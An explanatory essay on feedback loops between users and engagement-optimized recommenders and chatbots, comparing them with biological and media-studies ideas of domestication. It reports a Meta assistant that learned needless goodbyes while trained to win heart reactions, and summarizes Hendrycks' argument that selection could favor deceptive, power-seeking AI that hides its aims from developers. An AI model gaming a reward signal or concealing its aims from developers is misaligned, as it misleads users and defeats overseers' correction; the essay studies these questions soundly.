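# Mutual domestication between users and engagement-optimized AI systems

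## The feedback loop between users and engagement-optimized AI

Many large online services use software that learns from past use to decide what each user sees. The most common kind is the recommender system, which selects items such as videos, posts or songs. A newer kind is the chatbot, which uses a large language model to write replies rather than selecting existing ones. Some chatbots work as assistants, while others, called AI companions, play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Companies measure engagement with all of these products through clicks, minutes of use, messages sent and return visits. An engagement-optimized system is an AI product that its makers trained, tuned or chose because it raises engagement, whatever their stated goal.

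A company's stated goal can differ from what it measures without anyone lying. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company does not aim to hold users' attention. It also says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. If the company keeps a change to the product partly because more people came back, the product is to that extent optimized for engagement.

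People's use of an AI product generates data, the data change the product, and the changed product affects later use. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) puts this loop at the center of coevolution, which it defines as "a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other". The paper acknowledges that librarians, friends and television advertisements always influenced choices. But it argues that recommenders advise on more activities, tailor their advice more closely to each person, leave a more complete record, adapt faster (often with little human oversight) and involve more users and items interacting at once.

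"Coevolution" is a neutral term for the loop, whether it serves users well, serves them badly or changes without doing either. "Mutual domestication" is a stronger claim. The phrase, as applied to users and algorithms, comes from *The Mutual Domestication of Users and Algorithmic Recommendations on Netflix* (Siles, Espinoza-Rojas and colleagues, 2019), a study of Netflix viewers in Costa Rica. The study describes people fitting recommendations into their everyday lives while the platform works to turn them into ideal consumers. The second half of that description implies that users change in ways that favor the product, which needs its own evidence.

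### One turn of the loop in a video feed

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), a paper from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, gives an unusually concrete account of such a loop. It describes a recommender that keeps training after its release. The system records users' actions, such as clicking on or liking a video, in one stream and the features that went into each recommendation in another. A program then matches the two by a key unique to each request, because actions arrive out of order and sometimes days late. Each match becomes a training example that records roughly what a user did in particular circumstances.

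A training server uses the examples to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Every few minutes, it copies the changed parameters to the servers that answer users' requests. The next time the user asks for videos, the ranking is slightly different.

Someone has to decide which user actions an engagement-optimized system counts as success. In the short-video service behind *RECAP* (2026), a view is a success if it lasts more than seven seconds or reaches the end of the clip, and a video that appears on screen but meets neither condition counts as a negative. The profile of a user's interests then draws on up to 500 of the latest successful views, all of which began with videos the feed had offered.

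The same feedback loop now runs at very large scale. *TAGR* (2026) reports continuous training on live logs in the live-stream advertising system of Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The system serves more than 400 million people a day. A conventional recommender can only choose among existing videos, but Kuaishou has begun to remove that limit. In *Recommendation as Generation*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had software produce personalized advertising videos from a prediction of each user's interests, with user feedback as the main training objective. Advertising revenue rose by up to 1.87% compared with a strong existing system.

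The engineers do not measure the remaining step, in which the user changes. Liu and colleagues take it as given that interests shift, and they update their model quickly because a user interested in one topic may have moved on a minute later. But a model that tracks interests this closely works equally well whether a new interest came from a friend or from the previous fifty videos. To separate the two, a researcher needs to estimate the natural preference shift, the change that would have happened without the system's influence.

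Outsiders seldom have the data to study this loop. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, the typical dataset records what users chose but not what the system had recommended beforehand, and nobody outside the platforms knows how often they retrain their systems. They ask for records of the recommendations, users' reactions and the retraining at each turn of the loop. *Social Physics* (2026) adds that such systems often intervene on whole populations, leaving no untreated group for comparison.

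Simulations provide some of the missing evidence. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found that the loop made each simulated shopper's purchases more varied, while purchases across the population became less varied and more concentrated on a few popular items. This can happen without anyone in the market intending it. However, a simulation only shows what a loop can do under its assumptions. It doesn't measure how much real shoppers' behavior has changed.

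### One turn of the loop in a chatbot

The feedback loop is often slower in chatbots because user feedback changes their behavior through a new version of the model. Much of the updating relies on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers can't score millions of replies by hand, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict the scores.

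*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta logs users' conversations with the current version, and software filters them for privacy and safety and thins out near-duplicates. Trained annotators compare alternative replies and mark the more engaging one, and these choices are the reward model's main training data. Engineers also train other models on real traffic to predict whether a user will write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, then use those predictions to select good replies as training examples.

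After training, a random group of users gets the new version for a week while another group keeps the old one (an A/B test). If Meta adopts the new version, its conversations supply the data for the next round. Meta went through 15 versions this way, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024. Users influence the process indirectly by supplying the conversations and the test results, while annotators make most of the judgments in between.

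*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta also trained, for its general assistant, to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation includes some adjustment for how heavily people used the assistant on day one, but it does not show that earning hearts makes people stay.

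Hearts are a signal of engagement, but training the model to earn them produced a habit that cuts conversations short. People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. Under the strongest training for hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some test conversations, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who had given no sign of leaving.

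Users adapt as well. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes people learning which phrasings get useful answers, adjusting to a chatbot's conversational style and working around its limits. A chatbot that stores information about past exchanges then adapts to a person who has already adapted to it. The account is conceptual and does not measure the effect, but it identifies a second, faster loop inside the slow one. This loop runs between one user and one chatbot and does not require a new version of the model.

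### Behavior, preference and endorsed preference

*Feedback by Design* (2026) explains that developers distinguish explicit feedback, such as ratings and corrections, from implicit feedback, such as clicks, skips and time spent on an item. Both are records of behavior, not preferences. In discussing YouTube's short-video feed, *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) states that a recommender can only infer a user's preferences. For example, if three people watch the same long video to the end, their watch time is identical even if one presses "like", one presses "dislike" and one just scrolls on.

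Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define a preference as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking. Economists often infer preferences from choices and call them revealed preferences. Stated preferences come from answers to direct questions, but people don't always answer truthfully, and the wording affects what they say. Franklin and colleagues also cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observed behavior alone isn't enough to work out both a person's preferences and how rationally the person pursues them. Doing so also requires assumptions about what people ought to want, however many clicks a system records.

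*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models what happens when a platform ignores the difference. Its example is a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who takes this as a request for more may be making things worse. In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's interests count as the user's real ones. After each item in a feed, the impulsive self moves on to the next with probability *p*. Otherwise the reflective self decides. After each item it still wants to continue with probability *q*, and once it has had enough, it gains nothing more from the session. Until then, an item is worth *v* on average, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere.

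On these assumptions the average session length is

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

where the first term counts the items the user wanted and the second the items consumed after having had enough. The average net benefit is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *q* = 0.9, *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, a session at *p* = 0.5 lasts 11 items and leaves the user 4 units better off. If more compulsive content raises *p* to 0.8, the session grows to 14 items but the benefit drops to 1. At *p* = 0.9 the benefit would be −4, so a user who foresees this stops opening the app. A company that tracked session length would see only improvement until the user quit. The platform in this model intends to benefit users, and its only mistake is to assume that their behavior shows what they prefer.

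Return visits are a safer measure here only as long as the reflective self decides whether to open the app and judges visits as it did before. If months of use change what it wants, or make opening the app automatic, a return visit loses its value as evidence.

A third idea is the endorsed preference, which a person still approves of after reflecting on it and learning how it arose. These two conditions correspond to two concepts described by Franklin and colleagues. Meta-preferences are preferences about what one's preferences should be, while preference-change preferences are about how they form. Someone might be happy to love chess videos but still object on learning that a company had cultivated the taste to sell advertising. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in relying on reflection. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than calm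 ones, so letting reflection decide is already a choice about values.

In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 15 people a browser tool for steering their YouTube Shorts feed toward what they wanted on reflection. For one group, the tool prompted reflection and adjusted the feed automatically. The other group had to start the process themselves and rarely did. Over ten days, wanted content made up 49.3% of the prompted group's feeds and 58.7% of their watch time, compared with 20.3% and 21.0% for the other group. The exact figures mean little with so few people, but what they watched depended heavily on what the feed offered. That is a reason not to treat watch time as proof of what people would rather see.

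### Three ways to secure use

A product's effects on people can keep them using it. This can come about in three quite different ways, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

Use of a chatbot can rise as an unintended side effect of using it. For example, a person who has learned one chatbot's quirks may find a rival clumsy, even though nobody designed the first product to have that effect. To establish such an effect, a researcher would compare people who had the product with similar people who did not, and check whether having it increased later use. Rising use alone is not enough evidence. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time, but this could be because the product improved, users became more skilled, or they came to depend on it.

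Use can also rise because companies select for retention. A company tries many versions of its system and keeps those whose users return most, so whatever brought them back survives, whether accuracy, flattery or a trait nobody has noticed. The system doesn't need to intend this. Meta's engineers trained their character model on single replies by freezing a partial conversation and optimizing only the next response, so that step didn't take into account whether users returned the following week. But Meta judged each version using week-long tests that measured how regularly people came back. Evidence of selection comes from company records showing which versions were tried and which measure decided between them, together with an experiment showing that the surviving trait brings people back.

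In the third case, the system plans to increase use, in the limited sense that it chooses present outputs for their effect on future use. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) describes a reinforcement learning system at Kuaishou whose objective is to shorten the total time between a user's sessions, over many sessions. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a step in the same direction at Pinterest, where rankings balance immediate engagement against predicted later value. To show that a system plans, an investigator has to know what its objective covers and whether its outputs change when future visits stop counting toward that objective. Even a system that plans in this sense might bring people back by finding them better videos, without changing their preferences.

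So neither a growing audience nor an objective that rewards growth is enough to show that the loop is changing users in the product's favor rather than serving them better as they are. It is also unclear how to tell whether the user or the system has more causal influence on where both end up. Both change in every case described here, so a change in one of them cannot answer that question.

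## What domestication means in biology and what carries over to AI

Archaeologists and biologists face the same difficulty in the history of farming, because wheat and the lives of the people who grew it both changed. Researchers also disagree about what "domestication" means. Some definitions exclude the users of AI products, while others are so broad that almost any influence would count.

### Four definitions

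Zeder (2015), in *Core questions in domestication research*, defines domestication as a coevolutionary mutualism, a relationship in which both partners benefit and each evolves in response to the other. Over many generations, one partner has a large influence on the other's reproduction and care, which it uses to secure a more predictable supply of something it wants. The other partner does better than members of its own kind outside the relationship. Zeder distinguishes domestication from management and agriculture. People can tend a herd or sow a field for years without the animals or plants evolving in response.

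Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, also starts from mutualism but sets a stricter condition. One species must control another's fitness (how well it survives and reproduces) to gain resources or services. Ants that farm fungi qualify, because the controlling species need not be human. Purugganan doubts that humans are domesticated, because no other species controlled their fitness.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, define domestication as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to a niche that human activity creates. Their definition requires neither benefit nor control. They place populations on a spectrum of five categories, from those that thrive only without human disturbance to those that need it constantly. Only populations at the latter end, whose deaths exceed their births outside human-made surroundings,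 are domestic.

Under this definition, house sparrows are domestic, but horses are not, because they can sustain themselves in the wild. Dogs remain domestic even though 76 to 83% of them live outside direct human control, which is hard to reconcile with any definition based on control. Humans can't be domestic because they create the niche and, as Lord and colleagues write, "cannot be more or less adapted to it".

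Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) give the broadest definition in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*. They sorted earlier definitions by nine conditions, including benefit, control and intention, and kept only heritability and change across a population. They define domestication as a "change in heritable phenotypic traits in a population over time" that results from interactions with humans. Phenotypic traits are observable ones, such as size or behavior. The definition covers birds that evolve calmer stress responses near people, animals that evolve smaller horns under trophy hunting and, in principle, humans.

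Spengler and colleagues expect the objection that their definition is too broad, but they consider its breadth an advantage because it shows the scale of human influence on other life. For AI products, the breadth is a drawback because a term that covers every lasting effect of people on a population doesn't distinguish steering from other kinds of influence.

They also recount an exchange between Purugganan and Charles Clement, who studies Amazonian crops. Clement objected that domestication does not require control, and Purugganan replied that control is what sets it apart from other mutualisms. A feed or chatbot can influence people a great deal without controlling whether they survive or have children, so whether it can domesticate them depends largely on who is right.

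### Selection without a plan

Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder pursues a chosen trait, from unconscious selection, in which people change a breed simply by keeping the plants and animals they value most and discarding the rest. They do this "without a thought for altering the breed", as Darwin wrote in a passage that Spengler and colleagues quote.

People can domesticate wheat without intending to or even noticing. Wild populations contain plants whose ripe ears shatter and scatter their seed, along with some whose tougher stems hold on to the grain. People who cut ripe ears collect more from the tough plants. When they sow part of that harvest, the next field contains a higher share of tough plants, and over many seasons these take over.

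A trait's usefulness does not prove that people selected it for that use. Large grains raise yields, but an analysis of ancient grain measurements cited by Lord and colleagues attributes their size to competition between seedlings in human-made environments. Dry rice farming attracted the red junglefowl, the ancestor of the chicken, more than 500 years before chickens became part of people's diets.

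A company that runs A/B tests and keeps whichever version brings people back combines what Darwin called methodical and unconscious selection. It deliberately selects for return visits and unintentionally selects for whatever causes them. Meta's assistant, which was trained on users' heart reactions, started saying needless goodbyes in a similarly unplanned way.

Of the several routes into domestication that biologists describe, only the commensal pathway requires no intention on either side. An animal enters a niche that another species has created as a by-product of its own activity. The two grow used to each other, and a relationship that at first helped only the newcomer comes to help both. Inherited differences and control over reproduction may follow. Wolves probably became dogs this way, after scavenging around human camps.

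In *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism*, Brooker, Casey and colleagues (2020) tested the early steps of domestication on a reef in Belize, with a fish as the domesticator instead of a human. Longfin damselfish defend the patches of algae they eat, and swarms of tiny mysid shrimps gather there. In 30 trials, each with a different shrimp, the shrimps favored water that smelled of the damselfish and avoided water that smelled of a predator. When the researchers removed the damselfish, predators struck at the swarms 10.6 times on average, compared with 0.4 times when the fish stayed.

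The team then compared 30 damselfish that hosted shrimps with 30 that did not. The hosts spent more time chasing intruders and less time feeding, yet had larger energy reserves, probably because the shrimps' waste fertilizes the algae. Brooker and colleagues conclude that the fish domesticated the shrimps. They measured protection and body condition, not inherited change, so their conclusion depends on defining domestication by mutual support. Their method is worth copying whether or not the result counts as domestication, because they studied both partners, with and without the relationship.

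Users of a platform resemble the animals at the start of this pathway. They come for something useful, such as free videos, and get used to it, and the company finds it can profit from their presence. In animals, the pathway can lead to humans controlling their reproduction, but with users it stops well short of that.

In 1984 the archaeologist David Rindos asked whether humans domesticated grass or grass domesticated humans. He answered that one could equally well describe the plants as choosing people to protect and spread them. Spengler and colleagues accept this but prefer to say that both sides evolve in response to each other. Wheat benefits because people have remade ecosystems across the world so that it can grow there, and farmers benefit from a reliable supply of food.

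Both descriptions fit the same facts, so choosing between them doesn't tell us what caused those facts. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about cocker spaniels in *The Selfish Machine?*. Breeders' liking for floppy ears already explains why the trait spread, though one could also say that the dogs' genes trick breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich find the gene's point of view helpful mainly where no intelligent agent does the selecting. Engagement-optimized products fall between these two cases, because intelligent people choose the versions but may not know which trait brought users back.

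### Companies, models and users

Companies almost completely control the copying of their models. They decide which versions to train further, release and retire. Boudry and Friederich use control of reproduction as the test of domestication, and by that test they classify AI systems to date as domesticated. They give the example that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Zeder's and Purugganan's definitions also fit models about as well as they can fit anything that isn't alive. The company controls which models persist and earns money from them, while the model's "benefit" can only mean that more copies of it run.

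No company controls which users have children. A platform can recruit people and lose them, but a new user is not the offspring of an old one. Users do fit one part of Zeder's definition, since a platform works to secure a more predictable supply of a resource, their attention. But the platform has no significant influence over their reproduction, which both definitions require, so users meet neither. Companies also consist of people, so a company that domesticated its users would not be one species domesticating another.

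Dependence is less clear-cut. Models would stop running if people stopped providing electricity, hardware and maintenance. Lord and colleagues place a population at the far end of their spectrum only if it can sustain itself in human surroundings without direct care, as street dogs can. They treat captive populations separately. Broiler chickens, for example, reproduce poorly unless farmers closely manage their feeding. Most models are more like broiler chickens than street dogs. A person may come to rely on a chatbot, but a human population does not die out when a service closes.

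A new version of a model often starts from an earlier version's parameters or training data, so traits pass down a line of versions. Boudry and Friederich note that companies also borrow from one another, especially where developers release their models openly, which tangles the lines of descent. A user's children, however, don't biologically inherit anything the user learns from a feed. Spengler and colleagues exclude taming, training and conditioning from domestication because their effects aren't inherited. A person can tame a wolf pup, but that wolf's own pups won't inherit its tameness. By this standard, a feed or chatbot could at most tame its users.

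On the user side, "mutual domestication" is a metaphor. Lord and colleagues mention a more literal term, "codevelopment", for relationships in which the human side changes only culturally. This term fits cases where people pick up habits from a product and pass them to friends, while the company selects models by how those people respond. To apply it, a researcher would still have to show that each side changed in response to the other.

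### Milk, starch and proof of mutual change

If domestication is coevolution, humans should have evolved in response to the species they domesticated. A well-known possible example is lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk sugar in adulthood. Most people lose the ability to digest it after early childhood, but lactase persistence is common in populations with a long history of dairying.

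To show that lactase persistence coevolved with a trait in cattle or camels, a researcher would have to show that natural selection, rather than chance or migration, spread it after people began to keep these animals. Lactase persistence would also have to be a response to evolutionary change in the animals, not just to the availability of milk, and the animals would have to have evolved in response to people. Lord and colleagues say only that lactase persistence may be a response to domestication. Selection is hard to detect over less than 20,000 years in a species that lives as long as humans do. Even clear signs of selection in both species would not prove that each species' evolution caused the other's.

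Researchers disagree about whether farming led people to produce more amylase, the enzyme in saliva that breaks down starch. Some farming populations do produce more of it, and Spengler and colleagues consider this arguably one of the last clear examples of human adaptation to crops, after other researchers challenged or disproved the main ones. Lord and colleagues cite work that dates the selection to hundreds of thousands of years before agriculture. The two papers appeared on the same day in May 2025, so neither responds to the other. If the earlier date is right, people already had the trait when they began to farm, and the crops did not produce it. Likewise, someone who loves the videos in a feed may have had the taste before the feed existed.

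AI models are easier to compare with their ancestors than any crop is. Lord and colleagues explain that biologists can almost never compare a domestic population directly with its wild ancestor. The exceptions are long laboratory studies that preserve early stock. In one, researchers selected yeast for rapid growth over about 10,000 generations and used stored samples to trace which mutations had helped.

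A company can keep every old version of a model and run it again, but it can't go back and test its users as they were five years ago. Evidence of mutual change will therefore tend to be strong for the model and weak for the users, and even a detailed record of how the model changed can't show how its users changed.

### Signals that draw on human care

An animal can benefit from people without changing them, by triggering a response they already have. In *Domestication as the evolution of interspecies cooperative breeding*, Mueller and Willman suggest why humans might be especially open to this. Human infants need so much care that people other than the parents help raise them. Mueller and Willman propose that domestication results from this kind of cooperative breeding between species.

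Karen McComb and colleagues studied one such signal in *The cry embedded within the purr* (2009). They played 50 people recordings of ten cats purring, some made while the cats were seeking food and others in other situations, all at equal volume. Listeners judged the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant, even if they had never owned a cat. Those purrs contained a high-pitched component averaging about 380 hertz, within the range of a baby's cry. When the researchers removed only that component, listeners found the purrs less urgent.

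The experiment isolates the part of the sound that affects people's ratings, but it didn't measure whether anyone fed a cat. It also doesn't show where the sound came from. McComb suggested that individual cats learn to exaggerate it when it works. If so, the sound is partly learned within one household rather than evolved.

In *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds* (2015), Miho Nagasawa and colleagues looked for effects in both directions between dogs and their owners. They measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding between mothers and infants, in the urine of 30 dogs and their owners before and after each pair spent half an hour together. Levels rose in the dogs that gazed at their owners the longest, and in those owners. There was no such rise with 11 hand-raised wolves, which seldom looked their owners in the eye. In a second experiment, the team sprayed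 either oxytocin or salt water into the noses of 27 dogs. Female dogs that received oxytocin gazed at their owners for longer, and the owners' own oxytocin then rose.

The spray experiment is more persuasive because the researchers changed one partner and then saw an effect in the other, though only with female dogs. The wolf comparison is weaker evidence of coevolution because it involved few animals, and wolves and pet dogs differ in their everyday lives as well as their ancestry. Neither experiment tested whether humans had evolved in response to dogs. Dogs may simply benefit from a bonding response that evolved between human parents and their children.

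People's readiness to care is the part of the biology of domestication that carries over most directly to users. Relationship-seeking AI, which acts like a friend, could draw on this readiness without its makers having to understand or alter it. A person's attachment to a chatbot therefore doesn't by itself show that the product changed what they want, because the chatbot may just be meeting a need they already had.

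### Smartphones as parasites

*Evolving around humans*, by Lord, Larson and colleagues, classifies relationships by their effect on the evolutionary fitness of each population. In mutualism both gain, in commensalism one gains and the other is unaffected, and in parasitism one gains and the other is harmed. Biologists would call a cat that gets food by sounding like a baby a parasite if its owner only lost from the relationship, but the cat may give its owner plenty in return.

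The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argued in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in 2025 that smartphones have moved from mutualism to parasitism. They make the same case for general readers in Open Forum's *The six-legged smart phone*. They count something as a parasite if it benefits from a close relationship with a host and harms the host. Phones at first helped people keep in touch, find their way or look things up. Then some of the most popular apps came to serve the interests of their makers and advertisers more than those of their users, and used data on people's scrolling to help hold their attention. Brown and Brooks list lost sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders among the harms.

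Such shifts also happen in nature. On the Great Barrier Reef, larger fish let cleaner wrasse eat their parasites and dead skin. Sometimes a wrasse cheats and nips the fish it is cleaning. The fish may then chase the wrasse off or stop visiting. Biologists call this policing, and it works only if the exploited party can detect the exploitation and respond to it. Brown and Brooks argue that phone users struggle to do either. Companies don't advertise how their features hold attention, and people can't easily put down a phone they need for banking and government services. Brown and Brooks therefore favor collective measures, such as Australia's social media ban for minors and restrictions on addictive features.

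The biological test for parasitism is stricter than the one this argument uses, because it depends on the net effect on fitness. Poor sleep or low mood may harm a person without affecting survival or the number of children they have. Brown and Brooks themselves say that phones help people manage diabetes, so the net effect may differ between users. It is hard to work out even for farming. As Lord and colleagues point out, farming gave people more carbohydrates but also worse teeth and vitamin deficiencies, and the measles virus most likely came from cattle.

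It is also unclear what the parasite is. A phone has no offspring and no interests of its own, and the companies that profit are groups of people. In a press release from the Australian National University (*Smartphones*, 2025), Brown limits the claim to some apps and says users resemble hosts "at least some of the time". According to Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on online learning, the journal article describes smartphones as "symbiotic partners", which allows for benefits as well as harms. An economist could describe much the same situation as a conflict of interest between a firm and its customers. The biology is most useful for its attention to policing, because researchers can study whether users are able to notice exploitation and leave.

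A species can be both parasitic and domesticated. Bed bugs feed on people and live only in human structures, so Lord and colleagues classify them as parasites and as probably domestic. The two categories can overlap because parasitism concerns who gains and who loses, and domestication concerns which population changes and what it depends on. Similarly, a product could exploit people without changing their preferences, or change their preferences in ways that benefit them.

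### Whether selection makes AI systems selfish

In the parasite argument, companies have the exploitative aims. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection could give AI systems selfish aims of their own. Boudry and Friederich describe his argument and reply to it.

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the traits responsible. AI development meets all three, since many systems exist, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. In nature, selection usually favors selfishness, and altruism evolves mainly among relatives or between animals that return help. Hendrycks doubts that these exceptions would protect people from far more capable AI systems. He expects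 competition to push companies and governments to hand more decisions to the most effective systems, which would tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, whereas people who select with foresight get the traits they want. In their view, Hendrycks starts from a definition broad enough to include breeding but reaches a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

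Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated systems are safe. People have bred dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while controlling every copy. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without supervision, selfish traits could well evolve. A system that was already selfish might hide this from its developers to avoid elimination, but Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness Hendrycks needs to explain.

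Market competition is harder for Boudry and Friederich to dismiss because it can produce results that no company intended. Their main counterexample is aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators demand it. They concede that AI has a far wider range of uses than aviation and that engineers understand its inner workings poorly. They compare these engineers to plant breeders before modern genetics, who sometimes produced poisonous crops unexpectedly. But they don't think this ignorance makes selection blind in the way that favors selfishness.

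Boudry and Friederich's reply is effective against the general claim that competition will produce AI systems that seek their own survival, but less so against the concern about traits that hold users' attention. The people in charge can use foresight to remove only the traits they can see and want to remove. Passengers and regulators both notice a plane crash, but a user may never notice why a chatbot is hard to stop using, and the company may have little reason to find out. Boudry and Friederich include profit among the pressures that need not favor selfish systems. But where profit depends on attention, it can favor traits that keep people using the system, even if people control every copy and the model has no selfish aim.

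## How users adapt AI systems to themselves

Media researchers use "domestication" to describe how a household gradually makes a strange device its own, somewhat as people tame a wild animal. From the early 1990s, Roger Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and their colleagues studied how households did this with televisions and other devices. They were reacting against technological determinism, the view that a new technology changes society in ways its users can do little about.

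Silverstone divided domestication into stages. In appropriation, someone buys a device. In objectification, the household finds a place for it, such as a corner of the living room. In incorporation, it becomes part of the daily routine, as when a family eats dinner during the news. In conversion, people use it in their dealings with the outside world, for example by discussing last night's program at work.

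Silverstone saw these stages as a cycle because the way people use a product affects what companies sell next. With television this feedback was slow, and the set stayed the same however the family used it, whereas a feed can change while its user is still scrolling.

### Netflix in Costa Rica

Siles and colleagues adapted these stages to Netflix by interviewing 25 people in 2017 and early 2018. All described themselves as heavy users, most were well educated, and some worked in communications. Each interviewee opened their account on a projected screen and showed the researchers how they normally used it. The team identified five ways users and recommendations shape each other.

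One way users adapt AI systems is personalization, in which they build a profile that reflects them. Lara, 26, got angry when her sister's soap operas changed her Netflix recommendations, and told her sister to get her own account. Netflix encourages users to look after their profiles by labeling rows "Because you watched", which users take as a clue to how the system works.

In integration, people weigh recommendations against other advice. Catalina, who ran an audiovisual production company, said she followed other people's recommendations far more often than Netflix's. Rituals tie the service to particular times and places. Jimena, a freelance consultant, put on shows she had already seen for company while she ate lunch or ironed. Netflix records the device and the time of day, so it can adjust its suggestions to habits like hers.

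Resistance covers complaints and workarounds. Interviewees objected to stereotyped suggestions for Latin Americans and to paying US prices for a smaller catalog. A few disguised their location to reach foreign catalogs, which Netflix forbids. But nobody canceled in protest, and the only reason anyone gave for canceling was lack of money. Conversion, the last of the five, makes private viewing social. Adriana, a public relations specialist, traded recommendations in a WhatsApp group of about ten friends, most of them in Latin America. Netflix tried more than once to bring such exchanges into its product, with little success.

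Interviews like these are good evidence of what people do and why. Lara's viewing record alone would not show that her sister had chosen the soap operas, or that Lara minded. But interviews can't establish how much of a person's viewing the recommendations caused. Catalina's account is hard to reconcile with Netflix's 2012 estimate that 75% of viewing came from some sort of recommendation. Both could be right, since she may be unusual and the company may define recommendations broadly. Someone would have to run an A/B test on the recommendations to find out how much viewing they cause.

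A feeling of control is also weak evidence of actual control. Siles and colleagues point out that Netflix makes members aware that it is adapting to them, partly to get more feedback from them. *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services* (König, 2022) cites research suggesting that even placebo controls, which do nothing, can make users more satisfied.

### Reverse domestication

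Several Chinese media researchers write about "reverse domestication", in which people who fit a technology into their lives end up adjusting to it. They have applied the idea to students' procrastination, children's online spending and smart homes. For *Domestication and Reverse Domestication*, Li and Liu (2023) interviewed 20 people who spent more than 90 minutes a day watching live streams on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. One had liked and commented on many dance videos, and dance streams began to appear within a day or two. Another thought the "not interested" button was a trap, because people who used it to control the feed were still changing their behavior in a way the platform had prescribed.

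The trap argument counts both pressing the button and watching whatever appears as submission, so no behavior could show that a user was in control. Better evidence that users lacked control is that 55% of the interviewees knew little or nothing about algorithmic recommendation, which left them in a poor position to direct it. But Li and Liu chose heavy viewers and had no comparison group, so their interviews can't show whether Douyin created these people's habits or attracted people who already had them.

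### Acting now to shape later recommendations

Lara guarded her profile because she expected what she watched to affect later suggestions. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested how common such behavior is. In their model, a naive user responds to each item on its merits. A strategic user also considers how the response will affect later recommendations, and may skip a song they enjoy to avoid getting too many like it.

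The researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They analyzed data from 657 after excluding technical failures, inattentive participants and extreme values. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the general public's taste in music. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest received no new information. The player actually picked every song at random, so differences between the groups came from what people believed about the algorithm.

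People who had read about likes rated an average of 11.7 songs, while those who had read about listening time rated 6.4. Expecting personal recommendations led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes and to skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They also spent less time on each song, apparently giving up some enjoyment to provide more feedback.

Participants who read about likes may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. That explanation fits less well for those who expected recommendations, because their instructions didn't mention any particular button and they never saw the other group's instructions. People over 35 adapted too, although the researchers had expected mainly younger people to do so.

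In a survey afterward, about 47% of participants described similar behavior on services they used. ChatGPT sorted the answers, so the figure is rough. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others used private browsing or separate accounts to keep a passing interest off their record.

Such behavior makes engagement harder for companies to interpret. If likes rise after a change to the algorithm, people may be enjoying the new recommendations or trying to correct ones they dislike. The experiment shows that people try to steer the algorithm, but it can't show that they succeed, because nothing they did affected the songs they heard.

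### What feed controls change

Researchers test how feeds respond by running automated accounts that behave in a fixed way. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this with TikTok's mobile app in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They also found a way to copy one account's viewing history to new accounts, which let them compare accounts that had the same past but then behaved differently. This comparison is almost never available for real users.

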